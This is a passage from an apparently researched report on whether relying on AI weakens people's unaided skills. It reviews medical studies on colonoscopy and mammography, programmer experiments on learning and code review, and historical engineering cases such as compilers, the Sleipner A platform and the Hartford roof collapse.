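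The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 would have lowered the experienced Norwegian doctors' rate to about 21 percent, which is outside their interval. But the Polish estimate is uncertain, and odds ratios from 0.76 to 0.89 lie within both studies' intervals, so both are compatible with a modest loss among experienced doctors. A rough test of the difference between 0.69 and 0.93 gives a *p*-value of about 0.07, so chance could explain the disagreement. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

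The Norwegian trial is also a weak test of dependence, because the experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it and so had probably not come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors did find more with AI, but lost most of that gain when they stopped using it. Their odds ratio of 1.03 is lower than the raw percentages suggest because three of the seven, all with below-average detection rates, did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The ratio apparently adjusts for differences between doctors but not between patients. This group's patients in the last phase were older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, which both make polyps more common, so adjusting for patients too would probably bring the ratio somewhat below 1. These doctors had also gained well over a year's experience by then, which could hide a loss of skill.

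Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that any loss may disappear once AI is removed. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), counts against this. It followed a single centre for three years, with AI in half the examination rooms. The centre's 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) could get used to AI in one room and work without it in the next, much as the Polish doctors did from day to day. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had found many adenomas beforehand continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same.

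Doctors could have improved for unrelated reasons over three years, so even this result doesn't show that AI did no harm. An otherwise favourable editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the study included no beginners and that some of the AI's developers were on the research team. A February 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, describes a more worrying result in the same data. Doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the AI's boxes draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. The researchers matched the two groups but didn't randomise the patients, so those examined without AI may still have been sicker. If the letter is right, the AI was harming doctors' performance while they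 were using it, which is a separate problem from lost skill.

### Misled by an AI that is present

Radiologists provide the clearest evidence of that problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with a suggested category for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results.

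| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This was an early result from an artificial test. As Sánchez points out, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The table also doesn't include results for reading without suggestions, so part of each gap may come from the right suggestions helping. Still, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, which is some reason to think that a reviewer's own skill protects against the AI's mistakes even while the AI is in use.

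In a later eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they found a median of 71 percent alone but only 39 percent with the AI. With the AI, they also looked at those cancers less often and more briefly, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was there. An engineer could easily treat a design tool's empty list of warnings the same way.

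Training may not stop doctors from being misled by wrong AI advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given language model advice that included deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. In another experiment, doctors did about as badly when the same wrong advice was attributed to a human expert, so what looks like trust in machines may partly be a general readiness to take advice.

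All of these radiologists and doctors had the misleading advice in front of them, and the readers in the eye-tracking study did much better on the same kind of case without it. Their problem was automation bias, which switching off the AI would have solved, but switching it off would not help a doctor who can no longer find the cancer alone.

### Residents who train with AI

There is much less evidence on whether radiologists get worse at working unaided after using AI. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found only one direct study of unaided skill after exposure to AI, the Polish colonoscopy study. The search missed the Norwegian and Japanese studies, so it may also have missed work on radiologists. Scientific American reports that 77 percent of physicians in a 2026 survey of American health workers worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

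Studies of residents, who are doctors in specialist training, are more relevant to never-skilling. *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* summarises a French study in which Chassagnon and colleagues (2023) gave eight radiology residents an AI that marked abnormalities on chest X-rays. The residents' accuracy rose from 81 to 86 percent while they had the AI and returned to the starting level afterwards. They hadn't lost any skill, but apparently they hadn't learned anything lasting from the AI either. The less experienced Norwegians also lost most of their gain once they no longer had the AI.

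Residents seem to do better when AI is used to teach them. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review from November 2026, describes a randomised study of breast ultrasound in which 12 residents studied alone, with a computer-aided diagnosis system or with an expert. Those who used the system later scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by the expert and 38 for those who studied alone. With about four people in each group, the two-point gap means little, but the 14-point gap between the system and self-study is large. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that doctors trained with AI did better in their later independent colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. The study compared only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could have produced the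 difference.

Other studies of residents don't test what they can do unaided after using AI. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, had eight residents score lung damage on 150 chest X-rays without AI, with AI on request and with AI built into the display. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), a Singapore study, found that residents gained more from AI than senior colleagues did. These comparisons show how much AI changes a reading. A resident who performs almost at a consultant's level with AI may still read like a beginner without it, and a hospital that tests residents only with AI can't detect this.

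### How better results can hide weaker doctors

The strongest evidence for AI in medicine is about doctors and AI working together. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, one group had AI-supported mammography and the other had the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each image. The Lancet published the final results in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it, and false alarms were no more common. The percentages come from this calculation:

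share detected = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + cancers that surfaced before the next round)

Sánchez reports that, per 1,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers and another 1.55 surfaced later. Without AI, the figures were 5.0 and 1.76. Most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers, since the fall in later ones could be chance. The AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. This is an excellent result for a health service, but the trial did not test whether radiologists who had worked with AI could still read as well without it.

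Radiologists could have become much worse at finding cancers alone and still have found more with AI than they used to find without it. Suppose that they initially find 74 of every 100 cancers alone, and that an AI catches 60 percent of whatever they miss. If their skill slips so that they find only 65 alone, they and the AI together still find 86.

| Radiologists' skill | Found without AI | Found with AI |
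|---|---|---|
| As before | 74 | 90 |
| Weakened | 65 | 86 |

The weakened radiologists still do better with AI than they once did alone. Their unaided detection rate would have to fall to 35 out of 100 cancers before they and the AI together found fewer than the original 74. Because of their lost skill, they miss 4 more cancers in 100 when the AI works and 9 more when it fails. An automated checker could hide an engineer's decline in the same way, though the engineer and checker together will do worse than this if the engineer also starts to assume that a design with no warnings is sound.

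A decline in doctors' skills can also make AI look better than it is. A trial that began after the radiologists had lost some skill would show 86 cancers found with AI and 65 without, a difference of 21, although the hospital had gained only 12 over its original 74. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that a similar effect has exaggerated AI's benefit in colonoscopy trials, because the doctors working without AI in those trials may have been using it on other patients.

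*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) largely avoids this problem because it compares American veterans' hospitals that received AI devices with others that had not. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the 42 facilities with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the 97 without it. AI therefore seems to help even when the comparison group has not been exposed to it. The gain relative to the comparison hospitals was about five percentage points, smaller than the eight that Zhou cites from a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials. The difference could be due to weakened comparison groups in those trials, or to the veterans' doctors not using the AI on every patient.

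Working with AI doesn't always improve doctors' results. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a box on an image by looking inside it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial didn't test that explanation. If it is right, engineers who receive a finished design are more like the doctors with written cases than doctors checking boxes, and they would need design skill even to benefit from an AI that designs better than they do.

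Dominitz and colleagues say that the effect on doctors' unaided skill is still unknown, and it may soon be harder to measure. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that the results had helped persuade the veterans' health service to buy the devices for all its facilities. Once every facility uses them, the service will have no hospitals without the devices to use as a comparison.

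## What has AI done to programmers' ability to understand and review code?

Programmers have handed more of their work to AI than other engineers have, so if designing less makes people worse at checking, programmers should be among the first to show it. But nobody seems to have compared programmers' unaided checking before and after AI arrived, as researchers did for doctors using the Polish clinics' records. The closest experiments test whether people understand code that AI has just helped them write, so they are mostly about never-skilling.

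### An hour with an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before. They had 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Half had a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search.

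Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It had 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because a web search or an AI can easily fix a syntax error.

The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, which hosted the research. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), and chance alone would produce one that large in about one of every hundred experiments. The average AI user scored about as well as someone who ranked 77th out of 100 among those who had worked without AI.

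The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner on average, at roughly 23 minutes against 25, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap may slightly understate how much AI helped, because four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

The two groups differed most on the debugging questions and least on the code-reading ones. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that both groups had read plenty of code, but the people without AI had also had to work out why theirs failed. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median AI user. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, and each type had only a few questions, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the overall gap. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for code review, because a reviewer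 who can follow what a change does may still not see why it is wrong.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

| Pattern | What they did | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
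| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Delegation | Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Kept asking AI to check or fix the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

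The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as the programmers without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33 percent. This is weak evidence that AI does no harm to people who ask it to explain things, because the groups have between two and seven members and the best score in the table comes from two people. The programmers also chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with, and those who kept asking AI to fix their code may already have been struggling, which would also explain why they took longest. Anthropic warns in its summary that the patterns do not show cause and effect. Liu and colleagues' comparison of people who asked for hints with people who asked for answers has the same weakness.

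People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same on the quiz as people who pasted it in, so a firm that made its engineers retype AI-written code would probably teach them very little.

These results don't show that programmers lose skills they already have, because no one in the study had any skill with Trio beforehand. The programmers took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they would have remembered a month later. They also earned a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as they could, which gave them less reason to learn the library than they would have had at work. No one acted as a reviewer, deciding whether to accept a change that another person or an AI had written.

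### Agents instead of a chat window

Shen and Tamkin expected agents, which edit the code themselves, to do more harm than a chat assistant because users have to do even less. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by having 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the program themselves.

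The students with the agent finished faster and built more accurate pages than the chatbot group. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in some questions, and scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than the chatbot group. Among the agent's users, beginners handed in code as accurate as that of stronger programmers but understood it less, so the accuracy of the finished pages did not show how well a student understood the code.

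Next, everyone had to add features to their page with only the chatbot to help. The agent's users did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how well the first version worked, the agent's users did worse. They still preferred the agent, though they admitted that they understood less.

Half of the 12 questions asked students to recall what was in their code, such as which functions it contained. A reviewer doesn't need to remember that, because the code is on the screen. The gap in understanding also appeared in only three of the four question types. The fourth type showed a snippet and asked how the page would behave if someone changed it, which is probably the closest of the four to reviewing a change. Shen and Tamkin likewise found their smallest gap in code reading. Together, the experiments provide fairly clear evidence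 that people learn less about code when AI writes it, but much weaker evidence that they get worse at judging code in front of them.

### What developers say about their own skills

Many more studies simply ask developers how AI has affected them, and developers can be poor judges of this. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is probably out of date, but there is no obvious reason for people to have become better at judging themselves. They are sometimes right, as in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, where the programmers without AI correctly said they had learned more.

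*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. Some described what the company calls a "paradox of supervision", in which they need coding skill to supervise the AI but using it may erode that skill. A security engineer recalled an AI proposal that was clever in a dangerous way, which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. A senior engineer felt fairly safe because they mostly used AI where they already knew the right answer, but thought a junior colleague would need to make a deliberate effort to stay sharp. To keep in practice, some engineers occasionally do tasks by hand that they know the AI could do.

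Other engineers were not worried. One said that testing ideas faster had sped up learning. Another admitted to losing skills but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to", and a third doubted that coding would ever return to the way it was. These answers show a range of views but can't establish how common each one is. The survey was not anonymous, the respondents work for the company whose product they discussed, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply. The survey also dates from August 2025, when the company's models could do far less on their own.

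A larger share of developers reported lost skills in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of 137 software professionals in Bangladesh. Of these, 88 (64.2 percent) picked skill degradation from a list of problems they had experienced with AI-generated code. The same number said that AI had helped them significantly in learning new concepts or technologies, so at least 39 must have given both answers. The two answers are compatible, since someone can pick up a new framework with AI's help while getting worse at solving problems alone, or may have been thinking of colleagues when reporting skill degradation. Jahan and colleagues say that the answers do not establish any measurable change in ability.

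Developers' accounts of how they check code are no more reliable. In the same survey, 89.8 percent said they always or often verified AI-generated code before using it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25 percent said they thoroughly read every line before running it, and all but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. The two results are compatible if most people verify code by running the program and checking its output, which was the most common method in the second survey. People who said they read carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often. That may be because careful reading works, or because people who think of themselves as careful rate themselves favorably on both questions.

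### Does review move to a higher level?

Perhaps reviewers no longer need some of the skills they are losing. If tools can catch a misnamed variable or a missing test, a reviewer can spend the time asking whether the change solves the right problem and fits the rest of the system. Reviewers would then do less verification and more validation, which is what proof tools and automated tests do worst.

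Many reviewers say this is already happening. Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). They put the following statements to 322 people who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding.

| Since AI-assisted coding began | Agree | Disagree |
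|---|---|---|
| My reviews focus more on design, intent and other high-level concerns | 71% | 14% |
| I spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| My exchanges with authors feel less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| Review is less valuable for learning new ways to code | 50% | 28% |
| Review is less valuable for keeping up my understanding of the code | 43% | 38% |

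The last difference could be due to chance. The others are clear, but not all of them are improvements. Reviewers may put more effort into checking the purpose of a change because nobody has told them what it is. Of those asked, 49 percent said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify their own changes, while 26 percent said this happened less often. Reviewers may also move to a higher level of review because they have no time for the details. On this point, 47 percent said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19 percent said they did so less often.

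Judging a change at a high level also takes low-level knowledge. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. A reviewer who checked only whether the change had the right purpose would have approved it. Catching the fault required knowing what else depended on that code.

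Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used a language model to sort the arguments in 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. From these they built a theory of how AI affects code review, with 26 factors and 67 links between them. One link runs from high-level review to what they call comprehension debt, a gap in the reviewer's understanding of the code. According to the theory, a reviewer can pay close attention to design and still never learn how the code works, which makes later changes harder to judge. The theory is a set of hypotheses drawn from what people argue online, and some of the documents may be AI-written, so the number of documents that make a claim is little evidence that it is true.

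Experienced reviewers may be able to work at a higher level because they already know the level below. The senior engineer at Anthropic saw it that way, and Bainbridge said much the same of former manual operators. Newman and colleagues can't say how things look to the next generation of reviewers, because only 8 percent of their respondents had never reviewed code before AI-assisted coding.

### Can reviewing AI's code train reviewers?

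In the same online discussions, collected by Agarwal and colleagues, one writer asks, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" Another argues the opposite, that reviewing AI's changes "develops a critical eye for subtle bugs". A programmer who reviews ten changes a day sees more designs, and more kinds of mistake, than one who spends the week writing a single feature. AI can also explain an unfamiliar part of the program on request, which a busy colleague often can't. In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, AI assistance raises reviewers' skill, but spending less time coding lowers it.

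There is some evidence for optimism. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents who answered questions about using AI for review, 78 percent said it had improved their reviews and 4 percent said it had made them worse. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who asked the AI for explanations understood the library about as well as those who had no AI. *Evolving with AI* (2026), which analysed logs from developers' editing software, found that AI users kept debugging about as often as before, while people who didn't use AI gradually debugged less. The logs can't show how well the AI users debugged, however.

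Outside programming, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a study of a call centre where the AI assistant sometimes broke down. During these outages, staff who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced, which suggests that they had learned from its advice. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites an experiment on a decision-making task in which AI helped people while they had it but made no detectable difference to their skill afterwards.

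These results give good reason not to assume that AI always weakens people's skills. But better reviews with AI's help don't show that the reviewer has improved, just as better mammography results didn't show that radiologists had improved. In the same part of the survey, 46 percent of respondents worried, at least half the time, that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Reviewing more code also trains reviewers only if they read it, and it is doubtful that they did for many of the extra approvals without comment that He and colleagues counted.

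### More approvals and fewer comments

Records of reviewers' behaviour give some idea of whether they keep reading carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' changes to open-source projects over seven months of 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, the average number of comments per review on specific lines fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 to 0.79.

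Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had got used to approving changes and were looking less closely. But the agents also received updates during those months. If the share of sound changes rose by about seven percentage points, the reviewers were right to approve about seven points more, and they would have had fewer faults to comment on even if they still read every line.

Two further findings make better agents an unlikely explanation for the whole rise. The number of AI changes a person had already reviewed predicted approval better than the date did, whereas updates to the agents should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. The AI changes also did not get smaller. Still, someone who has reviewed fifty of an agent's changes may have learned when to trust it. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more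 lenient in general. This is consistent with growing trust in the agents, whether or not that trust was justified.

Agarwal and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite trend in open-source projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the AI-written changes that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to 14 percent, the usual share for human-written changes. Both trends could be real, because one concerns whether anyone reviews a change and the other concerns how closely they review it. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that AI-written changes look well reviewed if the person who told the agent to make a change counts as its reviewer, but not if that person counts as its author.

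### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have measured how well people who have used AI for months detect errors in code review without it. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 23 relevant studies of programming among more than 10,000 records, but it combines only their results for speed, amount of code and exams. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time, but asked how they felt their work had changed. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) tested people three times over six months, but on mathematics problems and with no comparison group.

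The present evidence doesn't show whether programmers have become worse at reviewing code. Reviewers might have forgotten a good deal, they might be as able as ever but less attentive, or they might have improved by reading more code. A rise in approvals is consistent with all three if the agents' code was improving at the same time. The missing experiment, a count of the faults reviewers overlook, would at least show whether they can still find errors when they try.

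Trattner sets out what such a test needs, for the related problem of people who check facts with AI's help. People should work without AI, on material they haven't seen before, and some time after they last practised. The researcher then compares groups who practised in different ways. For code review, the main comparison would be:

effect of AI use = share of faults caught after months of working with AI − share caught after the same months of coding by hand

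Testing everyone at the start as well would show whether either group had got worse, which the comparison alone cannot show. Both the initial test and the comparison are necessary. Among Volz's students, even those who kept practising with the slide rule got worse, so a researcher who studied only the calculator users would have blamed the calculator for their whole loss. Researchers would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every fault by rejecting every change.

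It would be hard to find programmers willing to code without AI for months, and even harder to make sure they did. Shen and Tamkin had trouble enforcing this in a study that took about an hour. In their first pilot, 35 percent of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did despite explicit warnings, so the researchers moved to another platform where they could record everyone's screen.

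## What happened when earlier software took over design work?

No published experiment shows whether programmers who rely on AI get worse at checking code, but engineers have handed work to software before. Programmers stopped writing machine instructions and chip designers stopped drawing most logic gates, and little seems to have gone wrong. But a North Sea oil platform and an arena roof in Connecticut both failed after their engineers trusted software.

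### From machine instructions to compilers

Before 1954, programmers wrote almost everything in machine language or in assembly language, a symbolic notation for the same instructions. Backus, who led the IBM team that built the FORTRAN compiler, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that programmers saw this work as a creative art and were convinced that nobody could automate it efficiently. They had some reason to think so, because earlier attempts had slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten. Backus feared that programmers would reject the compiler if its output ran only half as fast as hand-written code.

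IBM began distributing the compiler in the spring of 1957. By the autumn of 1958, it was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 or so computers of the model it was written for. At first it had many bugs, which customers reported by telegram, letter and telephone. The programmer who had written the faulty part tracked down each bug, and IBM sent correction cards to every installation. The way the compiler rearranged a program often astonished the team, but whoever had written that part of the compiler could work out why it had done so.

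Most programmers today never learned to write machine instructions, so this is largely a case of never-skilling. The skill survives among people who maintain compilers and in a few other fields. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives the example of cryptographic code, which must take the same time to run whatever the secret key is. Otherwise, an attacker can learn the key by timing the code. Most programming languages can't express that requirement, so programmers had to go back to assembly language. They could do without the skill only where their source code expressed everything that mattered.

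### From drawn gates to logic synthesis

Intel's engineers designed their early processors in pencil, transistor by transistor. For the 80286 processor of 1982, they first wrote a register-transfer-level (RTL) model, then translated it into circuit drawings by hand and compared simulations of the two, signal by signal. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) describes how synthesis software generated most of the 386's control logic, which controls what the rest of the chip does and when, although many people were sceptical at first. Engineers still drew the datapath, which does the arithmetic, because they could make it smaller and faster than the software could.

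Intel's engineers were still drawing datapaths for the Pentium in 1993. By then Intel had a tool that proved mathematically that a drawing matched its RTL. Synopsys had also announced a commercial synthesis tool, Design Compiler, in 1988, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Intel's engineers therefore gave up the skill gradually, beginning with the most tedious circuits, and kept practising it where it was still worthwhile. The software could also improve on people's work, since one of Intel's aims was to reduce the mistakes they made when translating by hand.

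### Compilers still make mistakes

All of this happened with imperfect tools. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and looked for a compiler whose version gave a different result from the rest.

Over three years, researchers testing compilers reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler they tested, including several that companies routinely use for safety-critical equipment, sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code. One version of GCC miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

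CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves a program's meaning, did far better. Csmith exposed six miscompilations in it, all in a part the proof did not cover. It also exposed an error in CompCert's description of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof, Csmith found no wrong code from the development version in about six years of processor time. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) reports that intensive random testing had still found no bugs in the verified parts.

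Yet very few people use verified compilers, as Eline (2026) points out in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025) describes bugs in current logic synthesis tools for programmable chips too, although new ones are getting harder to find. Programmers and chip designers let their skills lapse while their tools still had hundreds of faults, so something other than flawless tools must have protected them.

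### Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a gas platform with a concrete base 110 metres high, made of 24 hollow cells. Where the cells met, their walls enclosed small triangular shafts, called tricells, which were open at the top and filled with seawater. On 23 August 1991, contractors were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord so they could float the deck over it. This put the walls under the greatest water pressure they would ever face. A tricell wall broke, and the base sank within 18 minutes. The total loss was about $700 million.

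The designers had divided the base into 23,000 finite elements. The operator, Statoil, found that the calculated shear forces around the failed wall were only 53 percent of the correct values, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). Shear force tends to slide one slice of a wall past the next and is greatest near the wall's supports. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF traced the error to an inaccurate finite element approximation of the tricell.

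A simple check could probably have exposed the error. If water presses evenly with pressure *p* on a wall of span *L*, each metre of the wall's height carries a load of *pL*. The two ends share that load, so the shear at each end is roughly *pL*/2, however finely the computer model divides the wall. An engineer who compared this with the computer's figure would have found the computer's figure too low by almost half.

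The designers also overestimated how much shear the wall could take. The design firm later hired Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, who describe the case in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (2000). They also used finite elements, but with a model of reinforced concrete based on years of laboratory tests.

| Tricell wall | Depth of water |
|---|---|
| Failure predicted by the concrete code's shear rules | 120 m |
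| Strength required, with a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 m |
| Depth it should have withstood safely | 70 m |
| Actual failure (estimated) | 65 m |
| Failure predicted by the later analysis | 62 m |

Their first run produced the figure of 62 metres, which shows that better software could have caught the fault, although they presumably knew roughly where the wall had failed before it. They also calculated that the wall would have held for about another 20 metres if the designers had continued its steel shear reinforcement higher up. That would have saved the platform that day but left it well short of the required 105 metres.

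The errors went undetected mainly because too few checks were independent of the software. The software selected the critical places for engineers to check by hand, and it left out the tricell walls because its errors made them look safe. The hand checks therefore depended on the results they were supposed to test. Statoil's investigators found few independent evaluations of the analysis, and an expensive formal quality-assurance procedure also missed the errors.

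A lack of skill is a weaker explanation. Engineers designed the whole replacement by hand, using methods from the slide-rule era, and builders had finished most of it before the new computer results were ready. Some people who relied on the original analysis may still have lacked the skill to do this, and *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) calls for more teaching of basic structural mechanics. But skill at estimating loads might not have been enough. The code's rules predicted failure at 120 metres, so an engineer who had the correct shear force and followed those rules might still have approved the wall. Statoil's team likewise concluded that correct forces alone would not have led to a correct design, because the joint needed a separate detailed analysis.

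### The Hartford roof

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center was a steel frame measuring 91 by 110 metres. Its engineers had saved money with an unusual design and used an advanced computer program to verify it. In January 1978 the roof collapsed under heavy snow, a few hours after about 5,000 basketball fans had left.

Martin and Delatte (2001), in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse*, draw on the investigation by the engineering firm Lev Zetlin Associates. The computer model left out the frame's secondary bars and some of the places where the roof pressed on it. The designers had also assumed that braces held the long top bars at their midpoints, every 4.57 metres. Along the outer edges the braces did not do this, so the bars were free to bend over 9.14 metres. A slender bar under compression buckles at a load of

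*P* = π²*EI* / *L*²

where *E* and *I* describe the stiffness of its material and cross-section and *L* is its unsupported length. Doubling *L* cuts the buckling load to a quarter. The investigators found the worst bars overloaded by 852 percent.

There was plenty of warning. While the frame was still on the ground, inspectors told the engineers that some joints had sagged too far. After workers lifted it into place, it sagged twice as much as the computer had predicted, and the engineers replied such differences between theory and reality were to be expected. A subcontractor then found that panels would not fit the distorted frame, and the project manager told him to deal with it. Later a member of the public reported the sag, and the engineers reassured the city.

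The engineers' reply looks poor when the sag is compared with the frame's weight. The frame weighed about 1.28 times what they had assumed, and sag normally grows in proportion to weight. If the computer's prediction used the assumed weight, the extra steel explains a sag only 1.28 times as large as predicted. The remaining factor of about 1.6 means the real frame was much less stiff than the model, and resistance to buckling depends on stiffness.

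The failure here happened mostly because people ignored evidence. Even someone without training could see that the panels didn't fit. The project also lacked independent checks, since the city waived its usual peer review and the construction manager refused to hire a structural engineer to inspect the work. Hoke (2020), general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, adds that the designers did not know enough about the program to judge whether it suited the roof. That may be right, but this wasn't a case of deskilling, because engineers designing a roof in the early 1970s had presumably trained without such programs.

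Two collapses can't show how often trust in structural software leads to disaster, because nobody investigates the buildings that stay up. But the danger was known. One of the founders of NAFEMS, an association for engineering analysis, warned in the early 1970s that modelling errors were commonplace and that a "computer-aided catastrophe" was only a matter of time, according to the association's article *NBC06*.

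### When can a skill safely lapse?

The program that analysed Sleipner would presumably have given the same wrong shear every time it ran. Repeatability, which people often cite as the reason programmers can trust compilers, therefore helps only in combination with other conditions, and AI-generated designs meet some of these conditions better than others.

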